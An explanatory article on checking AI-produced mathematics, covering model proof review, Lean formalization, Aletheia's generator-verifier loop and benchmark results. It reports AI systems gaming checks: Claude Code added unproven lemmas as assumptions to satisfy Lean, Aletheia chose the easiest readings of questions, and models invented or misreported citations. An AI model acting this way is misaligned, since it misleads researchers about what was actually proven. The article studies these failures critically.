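Euiwoong Lee's geometric statement about random slices is harder to test with code because the same positive constant C has to work for any number of arrows. A program could test millions of arrangements and get a positive value each time, but the values might shrink toward zero as the number of arrows grew, leaving no positive C that works for all of them. Gemini had to prove that this could not happen. For abstract statements like this one, Woodruff and colleagues recommend translating the proof into a formal language such as Lean.

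## Having a model or a proof assistant check a proof

Code can test formulas and examples, but somebody still has to read the argument. Woodruff and colleagues warn that pasting a complex proof into a chat window and asking a model to check it often produces a superficial review or invented errors.

Part of the problem is length. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that checking a difficult argument takes a lot of written reasoning, and a single call to a model can run out of room before it has covered a whole paper. They also found that single calls are more likely to accept complicated claims without examining them. The invented errors may come from the request, since "find the mistakes" implies that there are some, just as "prove this" implies that the statement is true.

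Models can also wrongly assume that the theorem is true. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes AI judges that graded attempts to prove false statements. In one case, nearly every leading model gave 0.9 out of 1 to "proofs" that relied on made-up algebra. In another, judges marked down solvers that had correctly found a counterexample. Asking a reviewer whether the theorem is true, as well as whether the proof works, is therefore worthwhile.

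### The five-step review

The playbook's remedy is iterative self-correction, in which the model reviews its own review before delivering it. One prompt contains all five steps:

1. Write an objective review that covers only errors and possible improvements.
2. Criticize that review. Verify every derivation, look for hallucinations, and make sure that each claimed error is substantive.
3. Write a revised review that includes the corrections.
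4. Criticize the new version as well, and make sure it covers the whole paper, including the appendices.
5. Deliver a final review that meets strict mathematical standards.

The prompt uses the same two labels as the classifier proof's prompt, "Complete Proof" and "Structured Partial Progress", and also requires the model to mark each gap or unproven assumption with a specific tag. The researcher can then go straight to the tags, which is much easier than searching pages of fluent mathematics for a missing step.

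With this method, the same model writes the objections and judges them, so it can carry a misunderstanding from one round to the next. A researcher can paste each serious objection into a fresh conversation, along with the relevant part of the proof, and ask whether the objection is correct. Google built a checking step into Aletheia.

### A flaw in a cryptography preprint

Woodruff and colleagues tried the five-step prompt on a preprint by the cryptographers Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev about succinct non-interactive arguments, or SNARGs. These are very short certificates that a statement is true or a computation is correct. A phone could use one to check a cloud server's work without repeating it. Guan and Yogev claimed to have built a SNARG for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, assuming only that the "learning with errors" problem is hard.

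Learning with errors is the problem of recovering a secret from linear equations that contain small random errors. Cryptographers believe that even a quantum computer could not solve it efficiently. Existing SNARGs typically depend on idealized hash functions, less established assumptions or extremely complex techniques, so the new construction would have been a breakthrough.

The construction uses random values to compress a long proof into a short digest, which Guan and Yogev call a shadow. Their definition required any two valid proofs that look the same in the part under inspection to have identical shadows for every choice of random values, but the construction guaranteed this only with high probability.

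Suppose the shadows differ for one random value in a trillion trillion. Someone choosing at random will almost certainly never pick it, but a cheater can look for it and use it. The security proof assumed that once someone had opened a commitment to a proof, only one shadow was possible. A bad random value could allow a second, so the security proof no longer ruled out a convincing certificate for a false statement.

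Woodruff and colleagues sent the review to two other cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who studied it and the preprint independently. They confirmed that the flaw was fatal to the main theorem and noted that the review also contained less relevant objections. Guan and Yogev accepted the criticism and added a note in red to the preprint to say that the main proof had a gap. They later wrote up the case with Woodruff.

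This was a good error for a model to look for, because the definition and the construction were both in the paper and the model only had to detect that they didn't match. Specialists still had to confirm which objection mattered. The case is good evidence that an AI review can catch a serious error. It is weak evidence that the five steps were the reason, because Woodruff and colleagues do not report what the model would have found in the same preprint with a plain request, or how many other papers they tried.

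### Feedback for STOC authors

Google used the same approach on a larger scale for STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In November 2025, authors could choose to have a Gemini system, now called the Paper Assistant Tool, review their papers before the submission deadline. Woodruff promised in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that the program committee would not see the reviews.

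The tool ran on an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and gave authors a summary of their paper's contributions, a list of possible mistakes and improvements, and a list of typos. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) report in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that authors had opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the experiment.

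Cohen-Addad and Woodruff also report that 97% of authors found the feedback helpful, counting only those who agreed to let Google publish their answers. Jayaram and colleagues later reported figures from 124 responses: 92.7% called the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 55.8% thought it was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Flawed feedback could still help because the authors knew their own papers well and could quickly dismiss bad objections, which would be much harder for someone reviewing an unfamiliar proof.

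Of the respondents, 11.6% reported that the tool had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. One author described an "embarrassingly simple bug" that the team had missed for months. Fixing it required changing or adding seven or eight pages. Vijay Vazirani of the University of California, Irvine, fixed a fatal bug in an algorithm before the deadline.

Authors who found their review useful may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the rate across all submissions could be lower. The survey also can't measure how many errors the tool missed. Authors reported that it sometimes called a correct proof wrong, a problem Google was still working on in June 2026. Google has since offered the tool to authors at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and NeurIPS (2026) announced a similar program in April.

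### How many errors AI reviewers find

To measure what reviewers miss, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026) had AI models plant 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They then gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a detailed 978-line prompt. The table shows the percentage of errors each model found.

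| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |

This supports the playbook's criticism of plain requests, although the detailed prompt was not the five-step protocol. The choice of model mattered even more. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found more errors with a one-sentence prompt than Gemini did with the 978-line one. A long prompt may not be necessary, since shorter instructions raised GPT-5.5's score on those papers to 68.9%.

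Real errors are probably harder to find than planted ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that every review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a model had planted.

Jayaram and colleagues tested the Paper Assistant Tool on 29 real errors from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%), while the full tool, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). The tool divides a paper into segments, gives the harder ones more computation, and assigns agents to review each segment with the whole paper available. A final agent removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch references to nonexistent papers or theorems. In one paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim, while the tool built a counterexample to it. Jayaram and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this test.

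*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed errors. GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the known errors, even after eight runs. This doesn't contradict Google's result, because the papers were different and the model was small, but it is a reason not to expect 90% from whatever model is available.

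The researchers improved the results by rewriting each proof as a series of short blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. The model then checked one block at a time. In one competition proof, an early step showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {3, −5} is a counterexample, because it meets the first condition but contains both a positive and a negative number. This mistake is easy to miss in a long proof but stands out when the two statements are next to each other.

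When GPT-5.5 checked AI-written solutions to FirstProof problems block by block, it found 66% of the errors that expert referees had identified, compared with 54% when it read each proof whole. This test included only 16 solutions. Researchers can easily copy the method by hand by giving the model one lemma at a time, with the exact statements of any earlier results the lemma uses.

### False alarms

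Running a review many times finds more errors but also gives the researcher more objections to check. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of finding the critical one. After ten runs, the researcher has about 100 objections to read. If the runs are independent, there is still a 35% chance that none of them identifies the critical problem.

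Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by having the models review the same papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections were clearly false. But about 30% of objections to the mathematics were false on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections. Zubeldia and colleagues judged the mathematical objections with software from their own reviewing system, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, a researcher should be especially careful before changing an equation because a model objected to it.

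A model can also accept a flawed proof. In *LemmaBench* (2026), mathematicians agreed with 67% to 83% of an AI judge's acceptances, depending on which model wrote the proofs. The judge rejected some other proofs for imprecision that people would consider insignificant.

Finding errors and confirming them in separate steps can reduce both kinds of mistake. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors and another classifies each as unreal, minor or substantial. In one test on FirstProof solutions, reviewers were allowed to reject at most 5% of the correct proofs. Using a small open model, OSVerify rejected 58% of the wrong ones. A majority vote of 16 reviews rejected 35.9%, and a single review could stay within the limit only by accepting every proof.

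Liu also describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error that affected three places in the paper. Liu co-wrote the proof and works with the team behind OSVerify, so the example is favorable to OSVerify. Still, twelve clean reviews are weaker evidence than they seem, because models that read a proof in the same way may all miss the same error.

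### What Lean checks

Formal verification removes the need to trust a reviewer's judgment about each step. A person or a model translates the definitions, the theorem and the proof into a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof follows from the rules. Here is a short theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := ha.add hb
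```

The first line assumes that a and b are even natural numbers. The second states that their sum is even and proves it with a result from Lean's library. Without the assumption that b is even, this proof would fail. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing part of a proof, and Lean will record that the proof is incomplete.

If a proof assistant's kernel accepts a complete proof, the theorem follows from the axioms and libraries it uses. But Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that this applies only to the exact formal statement. The kernel cannot check whether that statement means what the author intended, or whether the result is new.

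### A plasma theorem in ten days

*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of what formal verification involves. The Vlasov–Maxwell–Landau equations describe how the charged particles in a plasma move, collide and interact with electric and magnetic fields. Vasily Ilin, a mathematician at the University of Washington, wanted to know which states of the plasma never change with time. Under certain conditions, the particles in such a state must be spread evenly, their velocities must follow a bell curve, the electric field must be zero, and the magnetic field must be constant.

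Deep Think produced the proof in a five-turn conversation. Ilin checked it by hand and found that it needed exact references but no mathematical corrections. Anthropic's Claude Code then translated it into Lean and sent individual lemmas to Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic. Aristotle proved 111 of the 220 submissions and disproved 28. Ilin writes that the disproofs were arguably more useful because they exposed false statements early.

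The formal version took ten days and came to about 10,400 lines. Ilin wrote none of the code but spent roughly 50 hours supervising. He paid $200 for a Claude subscription, though the same usage would have cost about $6,300 at API prices. Roughly half the code was supporting material, much of it missing from Lean's library, so a theorem in a field the library covers better might need much less work. For a researcher who cannot spare 50 hours, formalizing only the most doubtful lemma may be a reasonable compromise.

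Much of Ilin's supervision went into stopping Claude Code from weakening the theorem. When it could not prove a lemma, it often added the lemma to the main theorem as an assumption, which Ilin calls "hypothesis creep". At one point the theorem had 42 assumptions. Lean doesn't object to this, because a theorem with unnecessary assumptions can still have a valid proof. In the extreme case, the assumption is the conclusion:

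```lean
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (h : Even (a + b)) :
    Even (a + b) := h
```

Lean accepts this too, but it proves only that if a + b is even, then a + b is even. Ilin told Claude Code to leave a visible `sorry` instead of adding an assumption, and eventually reduced the 42 assumptions to 12. He also had it act as a hostile reviewer looking for reasons to reject the work. Later, at the suggestion of expert reviewers, the project added a proof that all 12 assumptions can hold at once, because a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is true but applies to nothing.

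Soon after Ilin announced the result, Sébastien Gouëzel, who helps maintain Lean's main library, found a mistake in the theorem's statement. Ilin had meant to assume that certain functions were infinitely differentiable, but a symbol in the statement required them to be analytic, which is a stricter condition. The proof compiled despite the mistake, and neither Ilin nor the AI had noticed it in ten days. Correcting it made the theorem stronger because it now assumed less, but a similar mistake elsewhere could have made the theorem useless.

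AI can help look for these mistakes, but it raises false alarms, as it does with ordinary proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that models caught most faulty translations into Lean but also flagged many good ones. The models were better at spotting mismatched definitions than at judging whether the Lean version preserved the mathematical meaning.

Larger proofs raise the same issue. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, for the case where an outside force acts on the fluid. It came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Liu reports a dispute over whether the formal statement matched the original claim. The formal statement is usually a tiny part of the code, but a specialist should read it closely, along with every definition it depends on.

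## Letting Aletheia draft, check and revise on its own

Ilin spent about 50 hours supervising his formal proof. Aletheia needs no supervision while it works, because it checks its own proofs, and it does so in ordinary language instead of Lean. Feng and colleagues divide the job among three subagents, each of which makes its own series of calls to a Gemini model:

1. The generator writes a candidate solution.
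2. The verifier reads it and either approves it, asks for minor repairs or rejects it outright.
3. After a request for repairs, the reviser fixes the solution and returns it to the verifier. After a rejection, the generator starts again.
4. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. If nothing has passed by then, Aletheia reports that it found no solution.

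Bateni's team manually made the same choice between repairing and restarting when they corrected one lemma in the existing conversation but started a new conversation for the main theorem.

The design also works with public models. Feng and colleagues point out that Huang and Yang had used a similar solver and verifier to bring GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A researcher can copy the design by using separate conversations for drafting, checking and repairing, and should set the limit on attempts in advance.

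### Why a separate check finds more errors

Feng and colleagues noticed that a model can find flaws it missed while writing a proof if it is shown the final proof without the reasoning that led to it. They suggest two possible explanations.

Training may encourage bluffing. If a blank answer earns nothing and a guess is sometimes right, a model does better by guessing. A long chain of reasoning can also make a wrong answer look well supported, so the model assigns it a higher probability than it would from the problem alone.

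Nobody has shown which explanation is right. A researcher could test this by giving two verifiers the same proof and attaching the original reasoning for only one of them. If the reasoning misleads the model, the verifier that sees it should miss more errors. Either way, a conversation opened to check a proof should contain only the finished argument.

### Scores, and what more compute adds

IMO-ProofBench Advanced has 30 problems, and human experts grade the written proofs. In the first version of their paper, Feng and colleagues reported that Aletheia scored 95.1%, compared with 65.7% for the July 2025 version of Deep Think. Their March revision gives 93% for Aletheia with the January 2026 base model, and 95% only with a newer model from February. Aletheia used no tools on this test.

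Most of the improvement since July came from Deep Think itself. The January version reached about 90% without Aletheia, and the loop added only around three points, though there was little room to improve. On the PhD-level exercises of FutureMath Basic, the loop added about eight points, from roughly 38% to 46%.

Google measured the effect of inference-time compute by running Deep Think with tools turned off. It ran the model only once on each problem at each level of compute, so no one could pick the best of several attempts. The January version needed about a hundredth of the compute to match the July version's scores on ProofBench. With a very large amount of compute, the January version could also solve Problem 6 from the 2025 Olympiad, which the July version had failed to solve.

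But the gains eventually leveled off. Mathematicians who assessed Deep Think also found that mistakes and hallucinations made it less effective at the longer arguments that research requires. Feng and colleagues concluded that more compute would not be enough, and built an agent.

### What abstention does to the scores

Aletheia abstains when no solution passes its own check. If an unanswered problem scores zero, then

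overall score = share of problems answered × accuracy on those answered.

On ProofBench, Aletheia answered 29 of the 30 problems. It scored 95.1% overall and 98.3% on the problems it answered. The March figures are 93% overall and 96% on answered problems. Abstention affects the overall score much more on FutureMath Basic, where Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems but got more than 82% of those right. If it answered 56%, for example, its overall score would be 0.56 × 0.82, or about 46%.

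Suppose a proof takes three hours to check, and Deep Think alone answers all of 100 such exercises, 38 of them correctly. Checking every proof would take 300 hours, or nearly eight hours per correct answer. Aletheia would return 56 proofs, 46 of them correct, and checking those would take 168 hours, or less than four hours per correct answer. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solutions in exchange for greater accuracy, since experts have little time for checking.

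Abstaining can't raise the overall score, because a blank answer scores no higher than a wrong one. It can lower the score if the verifier rejects a correct proof. Aletheia's higher overall scores must therefore come from the extra attempts and repairs.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a similar loop built on Nvidia's Nemotron models. The system starts with 128 attempts at a proof and checks each distinct one 64 times. If no proof passes after eight rounds, it still returns the one it ranks highest. That makes sense in a competition, where a flawed proof may earn partial credit and there is no penalty for submitting one, but a researcher would have to spend hours finding the flaw.

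### Why an approved proof can still be wrong

A verifier that works well on exercises can be much less useful on open problems, where fewer drafts are correct. Suppose it approves 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If 40% of 1,000 drafts are correct, it approves 360 correct proofs and 60 wrong ones, so 86% of the approved proofs are right. If only 2% are correct, it approves 18 correct proofs and 98 wrong ones, so only 16% are right. This may help explain why most of Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems were wrong, even though it returned nothing for 488 of the 700. However, that version also used a weaker model.

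Each extra attempt gives the verifier another chance to approve a wrong proof. If it approves 3% of wrong proofs and its mistakes are independent, twenty attempts at a problem the generator can't solve have a 46% chance of producing at least one approved proof. A proof approved on the first attempt therefore deserves more trust than one approved on the twentieth.

Abstention can also hide useful ideas. Lackenby found the key idea for his theorem in a proof that the AI co-mathematician had marked as incorrect, and he would not have seen it if the system had reported only that it found no solution. Researchers who know a field well may want to see the best rejected attempt, clearly labeled as rejected.

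A missing answer can also come from a technical error rather than a judgment on the mathematics. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a proof search in which three models reviewed a false claim. Two rejected it for mathematical reasons and the third failed with a technical error, but the software recorded all three as rejections. That did no harm here, but the same fault could cause a correct proof to be rejected. Anyone building a loop should record technical errors separately and rerun those checks.

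### Comparing Aletheia with Deep Think alone

Feng and colleagues tested Deep Think, with the same base model as Aletheia, on the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much compute per problem. It failed all three eigenweight prompts, although it reproduced the earlier result for one family of eigenweights.

The comparison favors Aletheia because Feng and colleagues chose the 13 problems after Aletheia had solved them. If two equally good systems each had a 60% chance of solving any given problem, the second would solve about 60% of the problems that the first had solved, or about eight out of 13. Deep Think might also have solved some problems that Aletheia missed, but this test couldn't show that. The eigenweight prompts favor Aletheia too, since Feng and colleagues included them because Aletheia had succeeded on them.

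The individual results suggest that web search may account for more of Aletheia's advantage here than the verifier does. Aletheia had found existing solutions in the literature for five of the 13 problems and produced its own arguments for the other eight. Deep Think solved only one of the five, but seven of the eight. Feng and colleagues do not say whether Deep Think could search the web in this comparison.

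ProofBench and FutureMath Basic are fairer tests of the loop because every problem counts, whichever system solves it. Aletheia beat Deep Think on both at every level of compute. The two systems' compute is matched only approximately, because Aletheia's use varies from problem to problem and Google can't control it precisely.

### Training the model to search

Without web access, the model often invented references. When asked about a property of a particular knot, it based its proof on a theorem from a nonexistent paper, which it attributed to Livingston and Naik and cited with a journal, volume and page numbers.

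Feng and colleagues found that internet access alone was not enough to keep the model from inventing references. After extensive training in using Google Search and browsing the web, it invented far fewer titles and authors, though it still sometimes misreported what real papers prove. A model with a search tool can still write a reference from memory, so someone working with an ordinary chat model should ask it to open each source.

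### First Proof, February 2026

A research problem can serve as a clean test only once, because its solution may be online afterward. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set ten questions, mostly lemmas, from their own research that they had already solved but not published. They released the questions on 5 February and gave everyone until the end of 13 February to answer them, when they published the answers.

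Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe two runs in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*. Run A used the February 2026 base model and run B the January one. The team pasted in the questions unchanged and gave no help. They then used one more prompt, written in advance, to have Deep Think analyze each problem independently before checking Aletheia's solution line by line. Deep Think had to label each solution correct, wrong or fixable, and rewrite the fixable ones.

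| Problem | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No answer | No answer |

Counting only the better run for each problem, Aletheia answered six of the ten, and a majority of experts judged each answer correct, meaning publishable after minor revisions. The experts were unanimous on all but the eighth problem, on symplectic geometry. None of them found an error in that proof, but two of the seven thought it left out too much detail at a step that smooths the edges of a surface.

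A researcher who runs the agent once should expect somewhat weaker results. Run A got four of its six answers right and run B got five of six, or nine of 12 in total. Picking the better answer where the runs differed also took mathematical expertise.

The additional check caught a wrong answer to Problem 3 that run B's own verifier had approved, but it let through all three unsuccessful answers in the table. It did mark run A's proof for Problem 7 as fixable, but the rewritten version was still wrong.

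That proof relied on a claim about the Euler characteristic. For a shape built from finitely many pieces, this number is found by alternately adding and subtracting the number of pieces of each dimension. If a symmetry swaps the pieces in pairs and leaves none in place, the number must be even. Run A used this conclusion without justifying the finiteness conditions it needs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 also had difficulty stating exactly why the step fails. Before testing their own checking agent on the proof, the researchers removed a second argument that might have distracted the agent and added an assumption that specialists take for granted.

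People struggled with the grading too. Before the deadline, Google's team guessed that run B's proof for Problem 7 was wrong, and three experts who looked quickly at run A's proof for Problem 8 accepted it. Closer reading reversed both verdicts. The correct proof for Problem 7 was the most impressive result, because a 2023 book had listed the question as open. The proof took at least ten times as much compute as the team had seen Aletheia use before.

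Other systems did less well, but the comparison is rough. The organizers had found in advance that GPT-5.2 Pro could solve Problems 9 and 10. OpenAI used an internal model and claimed six likely solutions. As Feng and colleagues understand it, experts accepted five. Two of the five were for Problems 4 and 6, which Aletheia had declined, so the two companies together solved eight of the ten. For some problems, people at OpenAI chose the best of several attempts, and OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says the process was "not as clean as we would like." Cursor, which makes coding tools, also produced a solution to Problem 6 without human help.

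Two researchers solved Problem 10 with the public version of Gemini 3 Deep Think by combining its best outputs. This took much less compute than Aletheia used for the same problem.

The result of this round is less independent than it may appear, because Google recruited the experts who judged Aletheia and some of them had ties to the company. The organizers did not grade the round.

### Later rounds

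For the second round, in June 2026, the organizers ran every system themselves and had about 30 experts grade the answers without knowing which system had written them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one of the four systems solved seven of the ten new problems. Referees often found that the answers explained routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones.

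*最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) reports that Aletheia could not take part because the organizers allowed only public models. Princeton's Momus, the only system built mainly on Gemini, came last, but its developers said technical faults had corrupted the run.

In the third round, in October, the organizers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they could not solve it. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0, a system should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, from a team led by researchers at ETH Zurich, solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none.

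Anthropic's entry, Siege, used Claude Opus 5.5 and declined five of the ten problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that it got three of the other five right. That is 60% of the problems it answered, compared with 70% for Astra, which answered all ten. A system that declines more often is not necessarily more accurate when it does answer, so it helps to check its accuracy on those answers as well as how many problems it declined.

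ProofCouncil's result is the best independent evidence so far that adding checks around a model helps on research problems. ProofCouncil relied on Astra but also used models from Anthropic and Google, which may catch errors that Astra would miss in its own work. It cost $1,888 for ten problems, compared with $36 for Astra alone. At those prices, it makes sense to start with a single query and pay for ProofCouncil only if the answer fails a check.

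No Google system took part in the third round, so Aletheia still has no result from a test that outsiders ran and graded. The organizers plan another round for January 2027.

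## Auditing what comes back

The First Proof organizers had solved their problems in advance and recruited experts to grade the answers. A researcher with an open problem usually has neither a known solution nor expert graders. When the model returns a claimed solution, the researcher still has to check whether the argument is valid, whether it answers the intended question, whether the sources contain what they are cited for, and whether the result is new.

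The Erdős problems provide the best evidence of how often answers fail these checks. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe running Aletheia from 2 to 9 December 2025 on the 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's Erdős Problems website then marked as open. Aletheia's verifier approved 212 answers. The mathematicians who checked them marked 12 as ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended, and graded the other 200:

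| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 graded | Share of the 700 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% | 19.6% |
| Technically correct (right under some reading of the question) | 63 | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| Of those 63, meaningfully correct (right under the intended reading) | 13 | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| Of those 13, apparently new | 4 | 2.0% | 0.6% |

The 6.5% figure is more useful to someone who already has an approved answer, and the 1.9% figure to someone choosing a problem from the list. The team had to check about 16 answers for each one that was meaningfully correct, and 53 for each new one.

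Feng and colleagues emphasized these figures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They point out that people who argue that AI speeds up science usually present cases in which it saved time, and leave out the hours spent checking wrong answers, fixing subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions.

### Two rounds of human checking

Few people can judge a proof in any given specialty, so the team screened the answers in two rounds. First, mathematicians who were mostly not experts on the problems quickly narrowed the answers to 27 candidates. Specialists then examined those carefully and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

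This saves specialists a lot of time, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that speed may have made the early judgments less reliable. If a non-specialist rejected a correct proof because the technique was unfamiliar, no specialist would have seen it, so there may have been more than 13 meaningfully correct answers. The split between "flawed" and "technically correct" is also less certain than the percentages suggest. Only 27 answers reached the specialists, so at least 36 of the 63 "technically correct" grades apparently came from the first round. Quick readers of Aletheia's First Proof answers made mistakes in both directions.

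A team that copies this method could have specialists recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. If 10% of the rejections were mistakes, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one.

### What the verifier's approval was worth

On Google's PhD-level exercises, more than 82% of the answers that Aletheia returned were correct. Its approval was far less reliable on the Erdős problems, partly because it was using a base model from November 2025, which Feng and colleagues describe as "substantially weaker" than the January 2026 version behind the benchmark results. The December figures therefore probably understate the reliability of later versions.

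Approval also means less on open problems than on exercises, because fewer drafts are correct. Whoever writes an exercise makes sure that it has an answer and is clearly worded, but many entries in Bloom's database had flawed wording or depended on conventions that nobody had given Aletheia. A verifier that compares a proof with the question as written cannot detect either issue.

Unclear questions explain only part of the gap, because most of the approved answers were wrong. Counting all 50 valid answers to unintended questions as successes would have raised the rate only to 31.5%.

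### Is the argument valid?

All four new solutions contained mistakes. Problem 1051 is about increasing whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … that grow very quickly. The question is whether the infinite sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … must be irrational. Aletheia proved that it must, but used strict inequalities in one lemma without justifying them. This was easy to fix, and Kevin Barreto, one of the study's authors, has since formalized the solution in Lean.

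Problem 1040 has two parts. Aletheia answered the first correctly with a simple example. Its proof for the second was invalid because it relied on a paper that proves the claim only under additional assumptions. Listing the claims in an answer and grading each one separately is better than accepting or rejecting the whole answer, because a researcher can then keep the correct result and discard the invalid proof.

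Aletheia's answers can be slow to check because it often explains the obvious at length. Its answer to Problem 705 amounted to finding the right theorem in the literature, yet it included a sentence pointing out that 4 ≤ 3 is a contradiction. Researchers can ask the model to remove any step the conclusion doesn't need, but they should then check the shorter version from the beginning, since the model may have changed the argument.

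### Does it answer the intended question?

Most of the 50 misdirected answers came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. For example, a "convolution" can combine values over pairs of numbers that add up to n (such as 2 and 4 for n = 6) or over pairs that multiply to n (such as 2 and 3). A theorem about one kind of convolution may be trivial for the other.

Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia tends to interpret a question in the way that is easiest to answer, even when an expert would immediately see that nobody intended that reading. They compare this to specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the wording of a task but misses its purpose.

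Problem 654 is a mild example. Take n points in the plane, with no four on the same circle. The question is whether at least one of them must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no:

1. Put half the points on the horizontal axis, at 2¹⁰, 2¹¹ and so on to the right of the center and at the same distances to the left.
2. Put the other half on the vertical axis in the same way, using powers of 3.
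3. Choose any point. The two members of each mirror-image pair on the other axis are equally far from it, so each pair contributes one distance instead of two. With 400 points, no point can have more than 299 different distances.
4. A circle through four of the points would have to pass through two on each axis. By a standard theorem about circles, a power of 2 would then have to equal a power of 3, which is impossible here.

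Aletheia also proved that distances along one axis never equal distances to the other. The argument doesn't need this, because any matches would only reduce the number of different distances.

The construction correctly answers the question on the website. But Erdős had elsewhere posed a harder version in which no three points may lie on a line, and Aletheia's construction puts half the points on each of two lines. Aletheia also attempted the harder version, but got it wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore count the answer as a partial solution.

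It is hard to tell how biased Aletheia is toward easy readings. Even a model that misread questions at random would find more proofs for the easy misreadings than for the hard ones. The verifier would approve those proofs because they are valid, so the approved answers would include many easy misreadings.

In either case, the remedy is to include the source's definitions in the prompt and have the model state how it interprets each technical term before it begins the proof. Comparing that interpretation with the original problem takes minutes and doesn't require reading the proof, so it makes sense to do it first. A very short solution to a question that has been open for decades is a good reason to check the wording again.

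Occasionally the original wording of a problem is wrong. Aletheia found a correct and nontrivial answer to Problem 75, which is about infinite graphs, as it was worded on Bloom's website. Outside experts then noticed that Erdős had meant a different version, which also limits the size of the graph. The site had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it, though he stated it correctly in two others. Formal verification would not have caught the mistake. Feng and colleagues left Problem 75 out of their 13 successes.

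### Do the sources contain what the model claims?

An invented paper is the easiest citation error to catch, because searching for the title reveals the problem. The model cited Theorem 3.1 from "Ozsváth-Szabó and Rasmussen invariants of some pretzel knots", a nonexistent knot-theory paper with a plausible title, attributed to Livingston and Naik.

Errors about real papers take longer to find. While working on a question about the divisors of whole numbers, a model that Feng and colleagues had trained to use search cited "a classical result by Galambos (1976)". According to the model, the result was that for almost every whole number, from some point on, each prime factor is larger than the product of all the smaller ones. For example, the prime factors of 1,806 are 2, 3, 7 and 43, and 3 is larger than 2, 7 is larger than 2 × 3, and 43 is larger than 2 × 3 × 7. Galambos did write the cited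 paper, but it doesn't contain that result, so checking only that the paper exists would not have revealed the error.

Aletheia's solution to Problem 652 had a more consequential error. The problem concerns n points in the plane, ranked by how many different distances each has to the others, starting with the fewest. The k-th point must have at least some multiple of √n distances, and the question is whether that multiple grows without limit as k increases. Aletheia cited a theorem from a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir. Feng and colleagues could find no such result, but they found a similar theorem, with different exponents, in a 1998 paper by the same two mathematicians.

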